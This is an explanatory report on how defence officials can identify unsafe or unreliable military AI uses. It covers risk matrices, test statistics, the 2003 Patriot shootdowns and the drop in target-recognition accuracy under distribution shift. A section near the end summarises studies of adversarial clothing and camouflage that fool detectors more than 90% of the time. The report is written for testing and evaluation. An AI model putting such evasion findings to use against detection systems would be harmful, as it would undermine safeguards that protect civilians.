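# Identifying unsafe and unreliable military uses of AI, and the role of outside experts

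## What makes a military use of AI unsafe or unreliable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in video, steer weapons, draft plans, order supplies and screen staff. Much of this AI is machine learning, in which developers train software on many examples until its answers are good enough, instead of writing out rules for it. The method works well on problems for which nobody could write the rules, but testers cannot tell from reading the program how it will behave next time. Some military uses kill people when they go wrong, while others only waste time. Defence ministries have to work out which uses are dangerous, ideally before they cause harm.

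An official may have several hundred military AI projects to review, and must decide whether to stop, restrict or approve each one. The Pentagon counted 378 in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The official assesses a use case, meaning one AI system doing one task in one setting. If the navy uses an image-recognition program to spot ships and the army uses the same program to spot tanks, those are two use cases, and the official may well approve one and stop the other.

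### The main uses

Target recognition is probably the best-known military use of AI. Maven, a project the Pentagon set up in 2017, detects and labels objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and engaging targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An armed drone that circles over a road and attacks any vehicle its software classes as a missile launcher would count, but not one that merely holds its course towards a target a pilot has picked. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza as signs of where war is heading.

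Militaries also use AI for much besides weapons. A decision-support system offers information or recommendations to a person who formally decides. A planning tool, for example, might propose several convoy routes and rank them by danger. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, do staff work. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes a hoped-for query to one such service, in which an engineer asks for every microcircuit bought in the past two years that failed a thermal shock test, along with better alternatives. Software can also forecast which engine parts a squadron will need next month or sort job applications. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the ministry's staff, covers language models in human resources work, as well as object recognition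 and mission planning.

In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) identified 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target. Grand-Clément argued that decision makers may find AI less controversial in these tasks, partly because it is less visible, but that the results affect later stages of an operation. An official who examined only the weapons would miss database errors that later lead to a strike.

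### Unsafe and unreliable are different faults

A military use of AI is unsafe if it is liable to cause unacceptable harm, whether or not the software works as designed. It is unreliable if the software does not perform its task to the required standard often enough in the conditions of use. People tend to confuse the two, and they often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Software that forecasts the need for engine parts would be unreliable if it were wrong one time in three. But if a storekeeper checks each order against the shelf, an error leads to a late delivery or surplus parts, and nobody gets hurt. The same software would also be unsafe if it ordered blood for a field hospital, because a shortage could harm patients.

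Suppose another program finds people carrying rifles in drone video and is right 99 times in 100. An army uses it to nominate targets in a valley where herdsmen carry rifles because of wolves. The program does its task well, but herdsmen die because the army treats anyone carrying a rifle there as a combatant. Better training data would not fix that. The official can ask for more data, more testing or a narrower job if a system is unreliable, but if it is reliable and still unsafe, the official has to change what people do with it or stop them from using it.

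### How things go wrong, and how testers look for it

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system goes wrong, with its cause and its effect. For example, the recogniser on an armed drone might label lorries with long grey tarpaulins as missile launchers, because most of the launchers in its training pictures had such covers, and the drone would then attack the lorries. An official who knows this can act on it, for instance by keeping the drone away from roads that hauliers use. The statement "The recogniser is 94% accurate" does not describe a failure mode.

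Every system also has an operational design domain, the stated conditions (place, weather, targets, opponent) in which its makers intend it to work. For the drone this might be open desert in daylight, two known types of launcher, and an enemy without decoys. Problems arise when someone uses the system outside those conditions. When British teams buy a civilian robot or vehicle that contains AI, the Ministry of Defence requires them to identify what it calls the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker intended and those of military service, and to test for any drop in performance. The ministry stresses that in war an adversary is trying to make the system fail.

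Distribution shift describes the same problem in terms of data, as a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Snow or a coat of paint on the launchers would cause such a shift. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a Department of Defense manual for testers, requires a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. It also asks testers to enable timely detection of data drift after the system enters service.

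Some failures happen only when a person acts on a machine's error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator who has approved two hundred correct labels in a row will probably spend less time on the next one, which may be wrong. Pentagon testers use the term more broadly, to include people who consistently trust automation too little as well as those who trust it too much. Language models pose their own version of the problem because their errors can be fluent and plausible. The Ministry of Defence notes that credible but incorrect outputs may mislead operators into poor decisions. It wants teams to identify the operator's other sources of information when software gives advice.

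Test and evaluation is the military process of measuring a system's performance before and after it enters service. Developmental testers test the system while it is being designed, and operational testers test it with its users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense manual for operational testers does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to systems that learn by trial and error, and will not until the procedures for them mature.

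Tests alone do not establish whether a system is fit for use, since each result describes one trial on one day. Assurance is evidence, arranged as an argument, that a system is fit for a stated use. For the drone, the claim might be that it will never attack outside a box drawn on the map. The supporting evidence would include an inspection of the code that enforces the box, a series of flight trials, and separate trials with satellite navigation jammed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes such arguments among its recommended practices. It also notes that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That seems right, and it places a heavy burden on testers.

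### Severity against likelihood

Safety engineers usually rank dangers on a grid by severity and probability. The American military version is in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and risk as the combination of the mishap's severity and its probability.

Severity has four grades. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible significant damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal means lost working days or at least $100,000, and negligible is anything less. Likelihood runs from frequent ("likely to occur often in the life of an item") down to improbable, which generally means less than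 one in a million. The two grades together give a risk level:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

In the example of the drone and the lorry, the hazard is that the recogniser confuses the two kinds of vehicle. The mishap is the driver's death, so its severity is catastrophic. If each drone makes 200 flights in its life and passes 50 civilian lorries on each, it has 10,000 chances to misidentify one. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it will attack about ten. The standard calls an event "probable" if it will occur several times in the life of an item, so the risk is High on the grid.

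If the engineers then bring the error rate down to one in a hundred million, each drone has about a one in 10,000 chance of ever attacking a lorry. That probability counts as remote, which lowers the risk level to Serious. A representative of the people who will use the drone must still formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious risk. If the engineers made such an attack improbable, the risk would fall to Medium, the lowest level for a catastrophic hazard unless they remove it altogether. The Department of Defense does not count training or warnings as removal. Where a mishap could kill, it tells engineers to avoid relying on procedures and training as the only safeguard.

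The attack on the herdsmen fits this scheme less well, because a mishap in the 2012 text involves *unintentional* death or damage, and the army fired at those men on purpose. The department partly addressed this problem in September 2023, when it added a definition of civilian harm to the standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced the change to a Pentagon plan for protecting civilians, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch.

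### Why likelihood is the harder entry

The severity of a failure depends mostly on what the software can trigger. An official can tell from a system diagram whether it can fire a weapon, and so whether a failure could kill someone. Estimating how likely a failure is takes evidence that is hard to get for software trained on data.

Very low error rates are hard to confirm partly because testing them takes so many trials. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). For testers to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires *n* to be at least about 3/*p*. Confirming an error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, which is feasible. Confirming a rate of one in a hundred million would take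 about 300 million correctly labelled pictures of civilian lorries, all taken in the conditions of use, and nobody has that many.

The formula also understates the risk, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the lorries the drone will meet. If one grey tarpaulin fools the recogniser, the next probably will too, so a rare error can suddenly become common when a haulage firm buys grey tarpaulins in bulk.

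Engineers can test a physical machine under relatively few conditions because they can infer how it will behave between them. An aircraft that flies well at two speeds will normally fly well at the speeds between them, and engineers can predict the exceptions from physics, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contrasts this with machine learning, where small changes in the input can produce sharp changes in the output. Bad results can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, even between conditions where the system worked well, and usually no theory predicts where. Standard test designs interpolate between tested points, so they tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

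The Department of Defense concludes that testers will typically have to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. This is good advice, but red teaming finds failure modes without showing how often they will occur. In war, that frequency depends partly on the enemy, since an opponent who learns about the tarpaulins will drape them over buses.

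Ordinary software was already hard to rate on the risk grid. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that the probability of failure of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", and told engineers to rate the severity and how much control the software has instead. Software goes in the top class if it could kill and acts with no chance for anyone to intervene. Its developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If they leave any of this undone, the programme records the software's contribution to risk as High.

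This is a sensible substitute for the missing number when people wrote the code. Reading the code of a trained recogniser reveals little about how it will handle tarpaulins, because its behaviour comes from the training data. A speaker at a National Defense Industrial Association conference in 2023 pointed out that the standard, which was then being revised, had no guidance on machine learning. The substitute also requires less analysis when independent safeguards stand between the software and the harm. A human operator looks like such a safeguard, but is not very independent if automation bias leads them to trust the software too readily.

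The MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) proposes a more radical fix, replacing the probability entry with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. Reviewers at least have evidence they can use to argue about safeguards, but they lose any estimate of how often people will die, which is what a commander would most like to know.

### A list, or a judgement each time

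For the official with several hundred projects, the easiest solution would be to draw up one list of unsafe or unreliable kinds of application and apply it to everything. Whether such a list can work depends on whether unreliability comes from the kind of application or from the particular system and setting.

The list has some advantages. Severity depends largely on the kind of use. Some tasks may also be impossible for any system. If a recruit's handwriting contains no information about whether the recruit will desert, no software can predict desertion from it, and the official can reject every handwriting project without testing any of them. A list is also quick to apply and hard for an enthusiastic supplier to argue against. Judging each case takes skilled assessors, who are scarce and must repeat their work whenever someone retrains the model or moves it to a new theatre.

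A drone's target-recognition software might be good enough in empty desert, against two known launchers, but the same software would be dangerous over a motorway. A list that banned target recognition would rule out the desert use, and one that allowed it would permit the motorway use. The Ministry of Defence refused to publish a list for this sort of reason. As a compromise, an official could list the uses that need close review and judge each one separately, but someone would still have to know which uses belong on the list.

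If systems from different makers fail at the same task, in different places and for the same reason, the problem is probably the task itself, and that task can go on a list of unsafe or unreliable uses. A list won't cover a system that works well in one place and badly in another, so officials have to ask about the place where it will be used.

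## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies radar tracks and soldiers watch them on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three men aboard. British and American investigators published findings that make it possible to follow these failures almost step by step. The Pentagon has yet to publish findings on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

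Patriot did not use machine learning; programmers wrote its classification rules by hand. The AI Incident Database includes one of the shootdowns as *Incident 445*, which stretches the term "AI". But the soldiers had about a minute to respond to a machine's label that they had been trained to trust, and they would have been in the same position if the label had come from a neural network. Ding (2024) argues more broadly in *Machine Failing* that military AI will reach the field as software, and that it may repeat the old failures if armed forces buy and develop it the way they bought Patriot.

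### The two shootdowns

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent the radio query that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no answer. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

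Some Patriot units then began keeping their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier and was near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to its command centre, where operators also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the track and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the US Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation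 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Hawley attributed the false missile track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The officer directing the battle ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, according to Hawley. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at anything the computer has classified as an incoming ballistic missile. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and, with no ballistic missile to find, locked onto White's aircraft.

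In Central Command's simpler version, operators at all three sites mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the command centre ordered a launch. Hawley's account seems better because it explains how a cautious order could kill someone. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports much the same sequence from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery that fired but left before the shootdown.

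Those sources also described a near miss. About 100 miles to the south, another crew's screen began showing the second F/A-18 in White's pair as a missile. They had orders to launch but held fire because they were farther from the supposed threat and had time to examine the flight data. The crew that shot White down could have pressed a tab to see the same data, which would have shown whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they launched their interceptors before anyone checked.

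### Two errors in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides, the military term for killing one's own side. Ding gives 25%, or 3 in 12, by including an incident on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery. Patriot did not fire and nobody died, so 18% is the better figure for how often its engagements went wrong.

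Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. With the same two errors, Patriot therefore shot down about one flight in 20,000. Such a rare error still accounted for nearly a fifth of the engagements because of the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything an operator searches. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

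To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent friendly flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

### How the failures combined

The events that led to the Tornado's destruction began with Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based these on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that an aircraft descending towards a runway could meet them. Using the system was therefore unsafe even though the computer worked as programmed. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

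A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. The battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder gives no answer, just as an enemy would. The Tornado's transponder had passed its test before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The procedure for aircraft with failed IFF helped only crews who knew about the failure.

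The battery was also supposed to have the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this isolation made it hard to get the codes. The isolation also kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, which might have shown that the track was friendly. The late shipment probably weakened two nominally separate safeguards, the codes and the link to headquarters.

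A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley's main complaint was that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

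The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms.

Nearly every part of the system worked in White's case, so an engineer who tested each part alone could have found no fault. Ding described how Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce a false missile track between them, even if each radar worked properly. It was sensible to keep the launchers on standby and to ready them when a missile seemed to be coming. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order to ready the launchers caused it to fire. The operators were reassured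 by the agreement between batteries, which was poor evidence if their radars had jointly created the track.

### What the investigators concluded

The British board listed eight contributory factors, from the missile criteria to the planning of air routes, and made 12 recommendations. The senior RAF commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should exchange a test signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Americans emphasized the transponder more. Central Command's inquiry, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. That may well be true, but if a crew can follow procedures and still kill two allies, the procedures need changing, as the British board said.

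The Defense Science Board's task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But the task force also found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, that air-defence systems did not share enough data, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended fixing the IFF, improving the shared air picture, and giving operators more control.

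The IFF problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Ding attributes this to the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, leaving testing with real operators until the design was nearly complete, when changes were slow and expensive. This explains the known faults well, but it explains less well an order that set off an automatic launch.

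Hawley's own investigation began in 2004, after the Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team blamed the crews less than the people who had designed their jobs. These designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for the machine's mistakes, a task people do badly. The crews showed automation bias, which their training encouraged. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley found that officials would be satisfied with little more than a person at the console.

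### The outside experts and their access

The Defense Science Board brought in scientists, engineers and executives to answer questions from Pentagon leaders. According to the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the Patriot task force's assignment included understanding the causes of all the fratricides. Its leaders were a retired Marine general and a member of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a university-run defence research centre. The other members were consultants or worked for Lincoln Laboratory or for defence contractors such as General Dynamics and SAIC. None listed Raytheon as an employer.

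They had very good access. Between August 2003 and April 2004 they held seven rounds of briefings and heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command, the National Security Agency and Raytheon. The full report is classified, so the public got only a short summary.

A weakness of the arrangement was that the task force's government adviser, who gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting, came from the Army office responsible for air and missile defence programmes. The members heard other views later, but the list of briefings includes none from Hawley's laboratory. Hawley's team delivered its first findings in October 2004, four months after the task force finished.

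The Army followed some of the advice. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, and it added more oversight to the chain of command for firing. Instructors began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and it kept reassigning soldiers before they became experts. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned.

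The Defense Science Board no longer exists in its earlier form. On 29 January, the Pentagon, now called the War Department, announced that it would merge the board with the Defense Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). The Innovation Board drew on technology and finance leaders and proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

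The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026) allows the merged board up to 40 members, whom the department does not pay beyond expenses. The board expires after two years unless the department renews it. It can still see secret evidence. For example, the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) scheduled three days of classified discussion in May about test sites on a Pacific atoll. But members work only on written tasks from senior officials, who need not take their advice. Outside experts who must wait for a request may arrive late, as the Patriot task force did, five months after the first shootdown.

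### Whether a classification would have flagged Patriot

An official who sorted the Army's weapons by kind of application in 2002 would probably have judged Patriot acceptable, because missile defence protects people and is one of the few military jobs for which humans are too slow. Patriot also had no assigned role against aircraft in the war. That restriction gave the pilots little protection, because the computer classified which targets were missiles. A rule that allows automatic fire at missiles but not at aircraft relies on the same classifier whose mistakes it is supposed to contain.

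An assessment of Patriot's use in a sky crowded with friendly aircraft would have done better. Exercises had exposed the IFF problem. Operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to Ding, the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Ding thought developers would have struggled to foresee the false tracks that led to White's death, but a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion. The Army acknowledged in an internal report, cited by Riggs, that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw a Raytheon employee burst into an operations centre in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18.

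The Army's original judgement about automatic mode was roughly right. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode could not reliably handle ambiguous situations in the air, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to use automatic mode because ballistic missiles came too fast for manual control. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and a specialist on the Army's later investigation said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. A better list in 1984 would not have helped much unless someone had reassessed automatic mode when its use changed.

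Some of this is hindsight, because nobody in 2002 could have predicted the exact events that killed White, which depended on a precaution units adopted only after the Tornado was shot down. Hawley thought specialists in human error are good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting how many they will make and when.

A ban would also have weakened missile defence. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. An official who raised concerns about the use in 2002 could have asked for much less than a ban: missile criteria based on Iraq's weapons, return routes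 that avoided the batteries, and a rule against isolated batteries firing on the basis of a missing IFF reply.

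## Testing target recognition outside its training conditions

Patriot's programmers had to write down what a hostile missile looks like. Developers of image-recognition software instead train a neural network to tell tanks, lorries and people apart, using labelled pictures.

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers using millions of adjustable values, called weights, to produce a score for each label, such as "tank" or "lorry". During training, a program compares the scores for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After the network has trained on many thousands of pictures, most of its answers are right. A detector, which searches a whole scene, also learns to draw a box around each object.

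Training a network only reduces its error on the training pictures. If every tank in them stood on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the grass would be as useful a clue as the gun barrel. Developers hold back some pictures for testing, but these usually come from the same places, so the network can score very well on them without having learned much about tanks. It may then mistake a tank on a road for a lorry.

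Even a network that relies on the vehicle itself can fail when the vehicle's appearance changes. A missile launcher has visible wheels and a long tube from the side, but from directly above it is roughly a rectangle. Snow hides its edges. An infrared camera records heat, so a launcher with a cold engine looks different from one that has just parked. An adversary can also cause distribution shift deliberately by camouflaging the launcher.

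### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that had learned from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He was more worried by the program's 90% confidence than by its low accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

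The 90% was never a measured success rate, and Simpson gave no figure for the program's accuracy with the first sensor, so people are mistaken when they sometimes describe this as a fall from 90% to 25%. Simpson had spoken only of data from a second sensor, but a 2026 article in Air Force Times attributed the 25% to "real conditions".

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so an outsider can't tell which change hurt performance. The published account doesn't include the name of any program, paper or data set, how many pictures the Air Force used, or what counted as a right answer. The 25% figure was a general's spoken estimate. The case is a good illustration of distribution shift, but weak evidence about how bad the problem usually is.

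### What recent tests found

Shaya (2026) provides better evidence in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by changing one thing at a time. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image the ground at night and through cloud. Shaya took a public collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models and trained a network on those from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in images from those scenes that were not used in training, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

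Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It still identified the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in new ones. When Shaya instead kept only the vehicle and a margin of ground around it, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so most of the drop must have another cause.

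The same shortcut exists in MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as the standard test for more than 25 years. Networks now score about 99% on it, but Shaya's network still scored 73% with the vehicle blanked out. A supplier's 99% score on MSTAR therefore gives an official only weak evidence that its recogniser can recognise a tank.

Accuracy also drops when the radar looks down at a different angle from those used in training. Shaya trained networks on pictures from some of these depression angles and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Training on more angles did not help if the total number of pictures stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one trained on the same number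 of pictures spread over 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%. Extra angles might help with many more pictures, but Shaya did not test that.

The most worrying result for a military user came from gaps in the training library. Shaya gave the network pictures of 30 vehicles at the test angle, but showed it the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had pictures at the test angle. Nearly 90% of the time, it labelled them as one of the other 30. It did reasonably well on those 30, so a user would have little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya describes the mislabellings as confident errors, but the experiment measured only the labels, not the network's confidence in them.

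Finding a vehicle is easier than telling 40 models of car, van and lorry apart. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested the easier task in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, with European Defence Fund money. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames showing people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and howitzers. Project partners had filmed the footage in France and in snowy Norway and had never released it, so no detector could have trained on it.

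The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground.

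These scores probably understate how well the detectors would serve a soldier. Some predicted boxes scored lower because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters for noticing the tank. The detectors were also trained without military data, which Liezenga and colleagues concluded is still crucial, so an army with a large library of its own data should do better. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so it is hard to separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

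Armed forces seldom publish results for the systems they use. An exception is Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with an overall rate of 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and the Pentagon may have improved the software a lot since then.

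### Deliberate deception

Enemies also try to fool recognisers on purpose. *AdvTiles* (2026) tested a computer-designed clothing pattern by filming people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The clothing defeated person detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide the wearer from both drone software and human observers, and reports much lower detection rates across several detectors.

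The evidence for vehicles is weaker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports "real-world" tests that used patterns printed on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. These tests did not reproduce the dust, distance and changing light of a battlefield.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that existing work on such attacks assumed unimpeded access to the AI model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the Air Force protects its systems properly. That is a good reason not to expect a 90% success rate in war. But if an army builds its system on a public detector, the enemy can practise on a copy of that detector. The study also found that defences against known attacks do not work against new ones.

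Camouflage may be enough to defeat automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. He considers autonomous targeting effective for large offensives against targets that are not hidden.

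### How testers find the edge

Testers measure a target recogniser's accuracy separately under different conditions, because a single accuracy figure is of little use for deciding where an army may use it. They start with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the recogniser is meant to work, and divide it into combinations of conditions. For a drone that looks for missile launchers in the desert, they might choose two kinds of ground, three times of day, three viewing angles and two distances, which makes 36 combinations. They collect test pictures for each combination, including pictures of civilian lorries.

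The average can hide a serious failure. If the recogniser is right 98% of the time in 35 of the 36 combinations and 30% of the time in the last, its average is still 96%. An army that often flies in that last combination, such as gravel at dusk, will get much lower accuracy than the average suggests.

Testers should also measure calibration, which is how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy. The software is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To check this, testers sort the answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. They can then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. In Simpson's experiment, if the software's 90% confidence was an average, the gap was about 65 percentage points.

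Calibration matters because users often rely on confidence to decide which labels a person should check. Suppose analysts review only labels with confidence below 80%, and the recogniser produces 1,000 labels at 90%. If it is well calibrated, about 100 wrong labels get through. If it is right only 25% of the time, about 750 get through, and the analysts see nothing unusual. Testers need to check calibration in each combination of conditions too, since overconfidence at dusk and underconfidence at noon can cancel out in the overall average.

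Finally, testers try conditions outside the domain, such as a steeper angle, light snow, a different camera or a decoy. They measure how fast accuracy falls and whether confidence falls with it. If both decline gradually, an operator has some warning, but if accuracy collapses while confidence stays high, the army needs a restriction that does not depend on the recogniser's confidence. Shaya suggests one for radar that requires no improvement to the network. The angle of each picture is always known, so the software can compare it with the angles in the training library and pass the picture to an analyst when the gap is large.

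### The rule of three

Suppose testers show the recogniser *n* civilian lorries and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. Its error rate *p* could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and take natural logarithms. This gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

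*p* ≈ 3/*n*

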